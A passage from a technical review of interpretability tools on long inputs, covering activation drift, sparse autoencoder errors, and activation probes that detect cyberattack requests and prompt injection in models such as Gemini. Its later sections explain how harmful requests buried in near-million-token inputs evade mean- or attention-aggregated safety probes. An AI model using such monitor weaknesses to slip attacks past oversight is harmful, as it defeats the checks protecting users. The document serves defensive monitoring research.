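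| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 9% | 126% | 90% |

The large variation in norm across all prompt tokens comes mostly from the start of the prompt, at least in the Llama and Qwen models. If 99 tokens in a 100-token prompt have equal norms, a first token with 14 times that norm is enough to produce a coefficient of variation of 114%. After the first few tokens, the variation between texts at a given position stabilized.

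Norms also hardly changed from one generated token to the next in most of the instruction-tuned models. They were less stable in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B when it generated text freely. Gemma's norms varied a lot even at the last prompt token, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where the architecture applies normalisation.

A stable norm is useful for steering because adding a fixed vector changes an activation's direction less when the activation's norm is larger. If norms grew during generation, the same vector would gradually lose its effect. These measurements suggest that this isn't a problem in most of the instruction-tuned models, at least for short outputs.

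Changes in norm may also have little effect on probes that ignore it. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on activations scaled to unit norm, and these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the original activations. Probes trained only on the norm performed close to chance. But activations can drift in direction even when their norm is stable, and the study didn't test its probes on long contexts.

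### How training on longer sequences changes hidden states

*Short Data, Long Context* compares two checkpoints of a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained the model on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on another 10 billion in sequences of 128,000. Each longer sequence was many short documents packed together, with a mask that stopped tokens from attending to other documents. The researchers gave both checkpoints the same input, a block of 2,048 tokens repeated 64 times.

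The difference between the two checkpoints' query states varied widely across coordinates and was largest in those that RoPE rotates slowly. The difference did not clearly increase with position. *Short Data, Long Context* interprets these results as a targeted adjustment of the coordinates that encode long distances, which works at all positions.

If this is right, extending a model's context also changes its activations on short prompts, and a tool fitted before the extension needs checking at every length. The longer sequences may not have caused all of the difference, though. The second stage also raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000, and any additional training on 10 billion tokens would change the weights. A checkpoint with the same additional training at 2,048 tokens would have separated these effects.

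The same paper also compares the repeated blocks within a single run. Activations of the same token in different blocks became less alike with each layer, although the similarity didn't fall steadily with distance. The paper attributes this to RoPE. But with RoPE, position affects attention logits only through the distance between tokens, so if the blocks can't attend to each other, their activations should be identical apart from rounding errors. If they can, later blocks have more tokens to attend to, which could also explain the difference.

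### State drift in recurrent models

In recurrent models such as Mamba, the state has a fixed size. With input $x_t$, state $s_t$ and output $y_t$, the update has the form

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} s_t ,$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are matrices. The state normally starts at zero.

Many recurrent models fail beyond their trained length, even though longer sequences give them no unseen position numbers or rotation angles and each step adds only one token. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* explains this with the *unexplored states hypothesis*: training on short sequences covers only some of the states that a long sequence produces, and the model performs poorly on the rest. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state's values nearly doubled between positions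 2,048 and 8,192.

Whether a model fails on longer sequences also depends on how much it was trained. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens failed on longer ones only after training on about 7.5 times the data usually considered optimal for its size. This fits the hypothesis, since a model should specialise more in familiar states the longer it trains on them.

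The researchers then tried different starting states during 100 steps of further training on three larger Mamba-2 models. Random noise helped the 370-million-parameter model a little but did not help the 780-million-parameter or 1.3-billion-parameter models. Noise with the mean and variance of real final states worked for the two smaller models but not for the largest. *State passing*, which starts each sequence from the final state of a different sequence, worked for all three up to 32,000 tokens. The models performed better on long sequences when the starting states were more realistic, which is good evidence for the hypothesis.

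State passing extended the usable length, as measured by perplexity, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training. It also kept the spread of the state's values stable past the trained length, and the models got better at tasks that need distant information. A small model trained from scratch to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 47% of the characters right at length 300 with state passing and 27% without it.

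### Drift in direction in linear attention

State passing doesn't help every recurrent model. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) studied models that read the rows of a table and predict a missing label. They trained the models on tables of up to 1,000 rows and tested them on tables of up to 128,000. State passing reduced the decline on larger tables for gated linear attention, but lowered the overall performance of DeltaNet, a model that partly overwrites its state at each step.

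To study the cause, they turned to the simplest model that showed the problem, causal linear attention, which adds a matrix to its state for every row:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top},$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function. The norms of the states grew at different rates in different layers. Training the model with normalised states did not stop the decline in performance, so growth in norm alone can't explain it.

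Separately, Schnurr and colleagues scaled the states to the same norm and compared their directions with those at 1,000 rows. In the causal model, the direction moved steadily further from this reference as rows were added, most of all in the deeper layers. In a non-causal version, where every row reads the same final state, the direction settled and performance held up. Drift in direction therefore accompanies the failure, but the experiments don't prove that the drift causes it.

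The rows come in no particular order, so the direction of their sum in the first layer should settle as more rows arrive. In the causal version, however, row 50,000 reads a much larger state than row 500 does, which may explain why the two versions differ. The second layer's inputs would then change with position, so its own sum would keep changing direction, and the effect would build up from layer to layer.

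DeltaNet has an additional problem because it learns how strongly to write each row into its state, and these updates stay too large beyond the trained length. Multiplying them by $256/(t+256)$ reduces them to 20% of their learned size at row 1,000 and 0.3% at row 100,000. With this change, DeltaNet continued to improve past 1,000 rows and declined only slightly on very large tables. The state had enough space, since DeltaNet did better than the softmax attention model when its weights were kept fixed and the state was optimised directly on 128,000 rows.

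### How few measurements reach 100,000 tokens

Within the trained length, positional vectors form, intrinsic dimension rises, and the first tokens differ in norm from later ones. The loss of attention sinks and the abrupt change in positional vectors occurred only beyond that length. The table shows how far the main measurements extend.

| Measurement | Trained length | Longest input |
|---|---|---|
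| Positional vectors in the six TinyLlama versions | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Positional vectors in Llama-3-8B | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Spread of the state in Mamba-2 130M | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Query states before and after long-context training | 2,048 and 128,000 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Direction of the state in linear attention | 1,000 rows | 128,000 rows |

Only the last two studies go past 100,000 tokens, and neither used ordinary text. One input was a single block repeated 64 times, and the others were synthetic tables. The state-passing models did process ordinary text at 128,000 tokens, but the result at that length is their perplexity, not a measurement of their states. These studies don't show whether the average activation still changes between token 10,000 and token 100,000 when a transformer reads a real document within a trained length of 128,000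 tokens.

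## Do sparse autoencoder features still work at later positions?

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on short texts. Gao and colleagues, for example, used texts of 64 tokens. A set of open SAEs for GPT-2 small from 2024, trained on texts of 128 tokens, broke down on longer texts, but SAEs for some other models did not.

### How to measure an SAE's error

In the general form that Lubana and colleagues use, SAE training minimises

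$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\Big),$$

where $D z_t$ is the reconstruction from the features $z_t$, $R$ is a penalty on using many features and $\lambda$ sets its strength. TopK SAEs have a fixed limit instead of the penalty.

The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that always outputs the mean activation. Researchers also run the model with the reconstructions in place of the original activations and measure how much its loss rises.

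### The breakdown in GPT-2

A second group of researchers found the problem in 2024, when they tested the open GPT-2 SAEs and got much worse results than the developer had reported. Replacing the activations after the first block with the SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 6.45, and its perplexity from about 27 to 630. The SAE still explained 95% of the variance in that test, so a low FVU doesn't guarantee that the model performs well with the reconstructions.

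The discrepancy came from the length of the test texts. The developer had used texts of 128 tokens, the training length, while the second group had used texts of any length. When the second group also limited its texts to 128 tokens, it reproduced the original results.

GPT-2 was trained on 1,024-token sequences, so its activations after position 128 were off-distribution only for the SAEs.

### Features that encode position

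GPT-2, an older model, adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding. The failure is easy to study in an SAE trained on this sum, before the first block, because no attention has taken place yet and neither the number nor the content of earlier tokens can affect the activations. Researchers can also compute every possible input to the SAE by adding each token's embedding to each position's vector.

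About 50 of this SAE's 24,576 features responded mainly to position. Each was active over a range of neighbouring positions, because neighbouring positions have similar vectors and giving every position its own feature would be wasteful.

After position 128, some of these features became active again, so the SAE was encoding late positions as much earlier ones. Features for particular tokens also became unreliable. One that normally detected arrows such as "->" was active on the word fragment "leep" late in the text. The SAE's reconstruction error became larger than the error from using a random vector of similar norm.

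The encoder's arithmetic explains why token features fail along with positional ones. For a token with embedding $e$ at position $t$, a feature with encoder weights $u$ and bias $b$ is active when

$$u\cdot e + u\cdot p_t + b > 0,$$

where $p_t$ is the position's vector. Suppose that $u\cdot e$ is 5 for an arrow and 0.5 for "leep", that $b$ is −3, and that $u\cdot p_t$ stays between −1 and 1 at the first 128 positions. The feature is then always active on arrows and never on "leep". If $u\cdot p_t$ is 3 at position 300, the sum for "leep" is 0.5 and the feature becomes active. Training could adjust the weights and bias only to the position vectors that occurred in it.

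Training such an SAE further on a few longer texts might repair it, since the missing vectors are part of GPT-2 and easy to supply.

### SAEs for models with rotary embeddings

SAEs for Pythia-70M were also trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, but they did not break down on longer texts. Pythia uses RoPE, so it adds no position vector to its embeddings. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of this difference, because the Pythia SAEs' training texts also varied in length, which may have helped.

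Activations in RoPE models still contain a lot of information about position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its activation. In each of eight models, seven of which use RoPE, the prediction explained at least 91% of the variance on texts of up to 128 tokens. The better results on Pythia therefore can't be due to a lack of positional information. More likely, they occur because the positional part of its activations changes quickly over the first few tokens and then levels off, so it is much the same at position 300 as at position 100.

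Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, provides similar evidence. In texts of 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error in the residual stream rose steeply over the first few tokens and then more and more slowly. One would expect this if activations contain more information as the text grows, while the SAE has roughly the same number of features to describe them. The results don't cover positions beyond 1,024 tokens, which was also the length of the SAEs' training texts.

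### A few huge tokens can dominate the error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can change with sequence length even if a sparse autoencoder works equally well at every position. This happens because the massive activations at the first token and a few others account for so much of the total variance that the error on ordinary tokens hardly affects the average.

Delisle and Tan split the variance into two parts. One lies along the *first principal component*, the direction in which activations vary most, which massive activations largely determine. They call the other part "content", though it is simply everything outside that direction and need not have any particular meaning. If the first component's share of the variance is $w_1$, then

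$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ was 99.9%. An SAE at that layer had a total error of 0.0004 but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, is a more extreme case. Its developers removed activations with very large norms from the training data. Delisle and Tan tested the SAE for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base that uses 50 features per token. With all tokens included, its total error was 0.225, but its content error was 20.8, about 20 times the error of always predicting the mean. Without the 0.82% of tokens with the largest norms, the total error was 0.329 and the content error was 0.337.

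Including the outliers made the total error look better, even though the SAE reconstructed them badly. Content made up only 0.9% of the variance across all tokens, so a content error of 20.8 added just 0.19 to the total. Without the outliers, the two measures nearly agree, and by both, the SAE leaves about a third of the variance in ordinary tokens unexplained.

### A length effect that comes from the metric

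The same paper tested a released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths:

| Text length | First component's share of variance | Total error | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The SAE's total error is five times as large on the longest texts as on the shortest, but its content error is slightly smaller.

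A simple calculation reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose every ordinary token contributes 1 unit of variance and the SAE fails to explain 0.19 of it. Suppose also that the outliers in each text contribute 900 units in total and that the SAE rebuilds them perfectly. For a text of $n$ tokens, the total error is then

$$\frac{0.19\,n}{n+900},$$

which gives 0.024, 0.069 and 0.132 for the three lengths. The SAE is equally good at every position in this calculation. The total error rises only because the outliers, which are easy to rebuild, make up less of a longer text.

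The measured figures are not fully comparable across lengths, because the texts of 128 and 512 tokens were separate chunks, while those of 2,049 tokens were documents joined by separators, so a new document sometimes started partway through. This may explain part of the difference in the last row, but the total error had already more than doubled between 128 and 512 tokens.

Leaving out the first position avoids the distortion in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations. For such models, one can exclude tokens by norm or report the content error separately.

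Scaling activation vectors to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, also helps. Delisle and Tan measured one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs and found that the content error was 1.03 times the total error after scaling, compared with 10.9 times on the original activations.

Even so, the GPT-2 SAEs did break down. GPT-2's loss rose when it had to use their reconstructions, and token features were active on the wrong words. Outliers in the denominator can't cause either problem.

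### Which features matter can depend on the first token

Researchers often pick features to study by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Massive activations distort this ranking too. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another SAE trained with a different random seed. Many different sets of features can add up to the same huge vector, and each training run produces a different set. Removing one feature from the set leaves a large error in the sum.

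When the GPT-2 experiment was repeated with ten seeds, ignoring the loss at the first position when ranking features raised the share of matches among the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%. The first position is a smaller part of a long text than of a short one, so a ranking made on short texts could differ from one made on long texts even if the features behave the same.

To address this, Delisle and Tan subtract the first principal component from the activation before passing it to the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for three of the models had used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with that component, so removing it frees features for other uses. Content error fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the other models.

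### Does a fixed number of features suit a growing context?

A deeper objection to ordinary SAEs is that their training objective ignores the order of tokens. The penalty in the objective is a sum with one term for each token and no terms that link tokens. Lubana and colleagues interpret it as a statement about probability, in which the prior distribution of the features is

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big).$$

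The objective implies that the features at each token are independent of those at every other token, and that the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 500. This conflicts with the finding that activations are non-stationary and occupy more dimensions as the text grows.

They also prove that if activations near some point vary in at least as many independent ways as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of features for neighbouring activations. For example, an SAE with one active feature can rebuild points along a line. If the points fill a flat sheet, it has to use different features for different parts of the sheet, even though the activations don't change abruptly.

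It is less clear how much harm the independence assumption does in practice. A prior is only a preference, so an SAE can still use similar features at neighbouring tokens if their activations are similar. Some SAEs also let the number of active features vary between tokens. BatchTopK, a common variant, limits the total for a whole batch of tokens, so a token late in a text can use more features than an early one.

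Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism first predicts as much of the activation as it can from earlier ones. Sparse features then describe the remainder, which is what the current token adds. Only this remainder has to be independent over time.

The method identified event boundaries in stories and produced smooth trajectories over user-assistant conversations. It also handled garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misinterpret at first, better than existing SAEs. Its main advantage for long contexts is that the part of the activation that accumulates with the text no longer takes up the limited number of sparse features available for new information.

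### Persistent SAEs

Temporal Feature Analysis assumes that one part of the activation carries context and the other doesn't. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead learns how long each feature should retain information.

They first checked whether the signal from a feature in an ordinary SAE persists after the feature is active. For each feature, they projected the activations at later tokens onto its direction and compared the result with the average projection over all tokens. For example, if the projection averages 2 over all tokens, 10 where the feature is active, and 6 five tokens later, half of the increase has persisted.

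The trace faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts made of sentences from different documents. Both kinds of text cover the same positions and contain normal sentences, so the difference must come from content that continues across sentences.

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a state. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is feature $j$'s activation at token $t$, the state is

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)},$$

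where $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999 (unrelated to the penalty strength above). The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from these states. With $\lambda_j = 0.5$, the trace of a past activation halves at every token. With 0.99 it halves about every 69 tokens, and with the maximum of 0.999 about every 693.

After training, most features faded quickly, and a small number faded slowly. This persistence reduced accuracy only slightly. On Gemma-2-2B, the Persistent SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE both explained 73% of the variance. On Pythia-160M, the Persistent SAE explained 93% and the BatchTopK SAE 94%. The Persistent SAE used slightly more features per token, about 22 compared with 19 or 20, and its states also contained non-zero entries left over from earlier tokens. When Luo and colleagues limited the states to 20 non-zero entries, reconstruction stayed within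 the range of ordinary SAEs.

Slow features seem to track the topic. In a test on joined exam questions from different subjects, a classifier trained on only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one trained on features chosen using the subject labels. But slow features were harder to describe from individual examples. On Gemma-2-2B, written explanations predicted their activity with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast features.

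The most practical test involved prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B as an outside monitor, feeding it records of agents that had read such text but not carried out the attack. They trained a classifier on the monitor's features at the end of the suspicious text and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAE features worked best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew, while slow features retained a clearer signal.

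This retention is partly built into the tool. At $\lambda_j = 0.999$, about 70% of a feature's state is left after 350 tokens, whether or not the monitor's own activations still contain any trace of the injection. Luo and colleagues think that slow features also become active again later, which would reflect information in the model, but the test doesn't separate this reactivation from the built-in retention. In another experiment, steering the monitor along directions taken from slow features changed its answer on whether an injection had occurred more than steering along directions from other features did. The slow features therefore affect the monitor, but the experiment doesn't show that they would affect the agent.

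A distance of 350 tokens is short for an agent, but longer than the 256-token sequences the Persistent SAEs were trained on. Luo and colleagues also report that their method reconstructs activations better than Temporal Feature Analysis, while adding about 16,000 parameters instead of about a billion. No independent group has confirmed this comparison.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

Another approach is to describe whole turns of a conversation instead of individual tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over each turn and train an SAE on the averages. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token but keeps the turn's topic and style.

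Turn averaging also makes long conversations much easier to inspect. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, and the SAE uses 128 features at a time. An ordinary SAE produces 1.28 million feature activations per layer, compared with 2,560 for a turn-averaged one.

The table shows reconstruction errors for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Der and colleagues divide the squared error by the mean squared norm instead of the variance, so these errors are not FVUs. The nested version is a single SAE in which half of the features must reconstruct the turn's average activation, and all of them together reconstruct each token's activation.

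| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The ordinary SAE does poorly on averaged activations because they are unlike any single activation in its training data. The turn-averaged SAE does even worse on single tokens, where its error is above 1, the error it would get by outputting zero. The nested SAE does nearly as well as the ordinary SAE on single tokens and nearly as well as the turn-averaged SAE on averages.

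In one example, an assistant wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, whereas the ordinary SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand because it showed a clear contrast, so we can't infer from it how often such contrasts occur.

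Averaging activations over a turn doesn't remove drift across a conversation. If the average activation shifts slowly with position, nearly all tokens in a turn shift together, so the shift remains in the turn's average. Turn length also affects the distribution of these averages, because token-level details cancel more fully in longer turns. A turn-averaged SAE therefore needs testing on late turns and on turns of different lengths.

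### Accurate reconstruction, different meaning

All these error measures test whether the features add up to the right activation, but not whether a feature still matches its label. The SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly even if a conversation reversed a feature's relation to the truth, as happened to the "factual" direction in Lampinen and colleagues' work.

Feature labels usually come from short excerpts. When Delisle and Tan tested written explanations of features, each example was a token with at most 32 tokens before it. A good score on such examples is little evidence that the explanation holds at token 10,000. Checking that would require testing the same explanation on tokens from late in long texts.

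A preliminary observation from Anthropic suggests that text length affects which features are active. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the features active on a text with those active on its translation. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. The overlap rose as the texts became longer.

Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations. The overlap might come from things unrelated to meaning, such as position features or weak activations caused by flaws in the SAE. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the text as it processes more tokens, and this representation might be similar in both languages.

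To decide between them, they compared single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences of paragraphs had a higher overlap than the first sentences, even though they are not longer on average. Features for late positions don't seem to explain this, because they should also raise the overlap between the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs, which was lower than the overlap between unrelated first sentences.

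Both results favour the explanation that the model builds up a fuller representation. Jermyn and Gurnee reach the same conclusion, although the newsletter presents its results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting.

Even if they are right, a feature's label may need to change with position. By the last sentence, some of the shared features probably describe the topic of the whole paragraph. Someone who sees such a feature active there could easily think it describes the sentence itself, even if the sentence never mentions the topic.

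## Do probes trained on short prompts work on long inputs?

A probe scores each token, then uses an aggregation rule to combine these into one score for the whole input. This rule can fail on long inputs even when the token scores are as accurate as on short ones. In tests on Gemini, probes missed from 0% to 99% of attacks in inputs of around a million tokens, and the aggregation rule seems to explain much of this range.

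### Four ways to combine token scores

Let $x_j$ be the activation at token $j$, and let $s_j = w \cdot x_j$ be the probe's score there. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several rules for combining $n$ such scores, including these four:

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j$ |
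| Attention | $\sum_{j} a_j s_j$, with $a_j = e^{u\cdot x_j} / \sum_i e^{u\cdot x_i}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Rolling window | $\max_t \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j$ |

In the attention rule, $u$ is a second learned vector that sets each token's weight. It is part of the probe and separate from the model's own attention heads. The rolling-window rule averages over every run of $m$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

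Kramár and colleagues use more elaborate probes in their work on Gemini. They first pass each activation through a small neural network. Their attention probe then adds up the results of several heads. Their rolling attention probe applies attention weights within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

### How a long input dilutes the score

Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores +4, while every other token scores −1. The probe raises an alarm when the total score is above 0. With 150 other tokens around the request, the mean is

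$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 150 \times 1}{200} = 0.25,$$

so the probe detects it. In an input of a million tokens, the same 50 tokens leave the mean at −0.99975. In fact, the mean reaches 0 at only 250 tokens, so this probe misses the request in any text longer than about a page.

The table compares the rules on this example. For the attention rule, we assume that $u\cdot x_j$ is 5 higher for the request's tokens than for the others, which gives each request token about 148 times as much weight as any other token.

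| Rule | Score at 200 tokens | Score at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Attention, with a gap of 5 | 3.90 | −0.96 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | 4 | 4 |

The attention rule fails for the same reason that attention disperses inside the model. To score above 0 at a million tokens, it would need a gap of at least 8.5. At 200 tokens, it would work even without a gap, so training on short texts does little to produce a large one.

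Lowering the threshold can't fix the mean rule. The mean score of a million-token input is only 0.00025 higher with the request than without it. If the scores of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of a million of them has a standard deviation of 0.001, four times that difference.

### How a maximum rule multiplies false alarms

The maximum rule has the opposite problem. If a harmless token scores above the threshold with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

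$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If a probe wrongly flags one token per million on average, it raises a false alarm on about 1% of 10,000-token inputs and 63% of million-token inputs. To keep false alarms to 1% of million-token inputs, it could wrongly flag only one token per 100 million.

In practice, false positives on different tokens aren't independent. A file of security code may contain dozens of them, while most other files contain none. This clustering makes the false-alarm rate per input lower than it would be if the errors were independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that without independence, the rate can be anywhere between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). A developer therefore can't work out how often the probe will falsely flag long inputs from the token-level error rate alone.

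A rolling window filters out some isolated errors. If a single harmless token scores +6 and its neighbours score −1, the maximum rule raises an alarm, but the average over ten tokens is −0.3. The 50-token request still scores 4.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that probes raise false alarms on legitimate conversations between experts because their scoring rules let a few tokens dominate. These conversations contain many of the same technical terms as requests for help with weapons. Their probe instead averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and its training penalises uneven scores on harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong existing probes.

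The eight windows can overlap. A new window starts at every token, so one extreme token raises 16 windows and can fill all eight places by itself. Averaging within each window and the training penalty probably do more to suppress isolated errors than using eight windows does. A longer text also still has more chances to produce eight high windows, because the number used stays fixed.

### The Gemini study

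In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of probes on long inputs. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from activations halfway through the layers of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. They trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data.

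The long harmless inputs were coding questions from real users, with whole code repositories added before or after them. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks similarly combined code repositories with a harmful request, which came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

The table shows how many attacks each probe missed and how many harmless inputs it flagged.

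| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
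| Attention, maximum at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |

The linear mean and attention probes do nearly as well as the others on short attacks, so a developer who tested only on short prompts wouldn't know that they fail on long ones. Their low false-alarm rates on long inputs don't show that they work well, because they rarely raise any alarm there.

Training on long inputs solved the problem for the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations of million-token inputs didn't all fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling attention probe did about as well after training only on short inputs. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231, so 3.0% probably means seven missed attacks and 1.3% about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

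Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to redesign the attention probe. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a design that takes maxima over tokens. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs. They trained the probe on short inputs, but the search used some long ones to compare designs, so its success isn't purely generalisation from short text.

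Classifiers that read the text itself can also fail on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model prompted to detect attacks, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% and 6.1%.

### How much of the failure is activation drift?

Several details of the study suggest that activations in long contexts are still readable to the probe, despite the 99.1%. The following argument is an inference from the study's results, because Kramár and colleagues did not measure activation drift.

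The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks with its usual rule and none with a maximum rule. The tokens of the attacks must often have received high scores that the usual rule then averaged away. The perfect detection rate alone is weak evidence for this, because the probe with the maximum rule also flagged 44% of harmless code, so it would flag many attacks just for the code around them. But with a stricter threshold, the same type of probe missed 2.2% of long attacks and flagged 3.8% of long harmless inputs, which is possible only if its token scores still distinguished attacks from ordinary code.

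Some of the long attacks begin with the harmful request. Later text can't change earlier activations, so the request's tokens score exactly what they would in a short prompt. Yet the mean probe caught only about two of the 231 long attacks, so it must have missed nearly all of these as well. Those misses can only come from the scores of the code that follows, which lower the average. A probe that uses the maximum score can't miss a request at the start that it would have caught on its own, because later tokens can't lower the maximum.

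The increase in false alarms could also have happened without drift. With the maximum rule, the attention probe flagged 1.9% of short harmless prompts. If a long input behaved like 30 independent short ones, the probe would flag about 44% of long inputs, which matches the measured rate. The long inputs are probably much more than 30 times as long as typical short ones, so the extra tokens are more than enough to explain the increase.

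Much of the failure therefore comes from aggregation, but the activations may still have shifted. The same code could score slightly higher or lower near the end of a long input than near the beginning, and these results might not reveal the difference. Checking for this would require comparing the scores of individual tokens at different positions, which the study doesn't report.

### Setting thresholds for different lengths

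Part of the problem with the maximum rule is that Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short inputs and then used it at every length. They picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. For the stricter threshold, a false alarm counted 50 times as much.

| Attention probe with maximum rule | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
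|---|---|---|
| Long harmless inputs flagged | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| Long attacks missed | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.4% | 24.1% |

The new weighting may also have selected a different random seed, so the threshold might not explain the whole change. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a stricter threshold. False alarms on long inputs fall greatly, but the probe also misses more short attacks, even though false alarms on short prompts were never the main problem.

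A threshold that rises with length could avoid this trade-off. If the scores of harmless tokens follow a normal distribution, a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above their mean produces about one false score per million tokens, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate at 10,000 tokens. Keeping that rate at a million tokens takes a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations, a small enough increase that a clear attack would still score above it. But real scores may include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so a developer would need to set the threshold using real harmless inputs of each length.

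This takes a fair amount of data. Suppose one sets the threshold at the highest score among $k$ independent harmless inputs. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, Gao shows that $k$ must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-\alpha)} .$$

This means at least 59 harmless inputs for a 5% false-alarm rate and at least 299 for a 1% rate. A developer who wants a separate threshold for each of five length ranges would need that many in each range. The 812 long harmless inputs in the Gemini study would be enough for one range at 1%.

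### Conversations with several turns

The Gemini study also tested conversations that begin harmlessly and gradually become malicious, along with harmless conversations about security. The results follow a different pattern from those for long inputs.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
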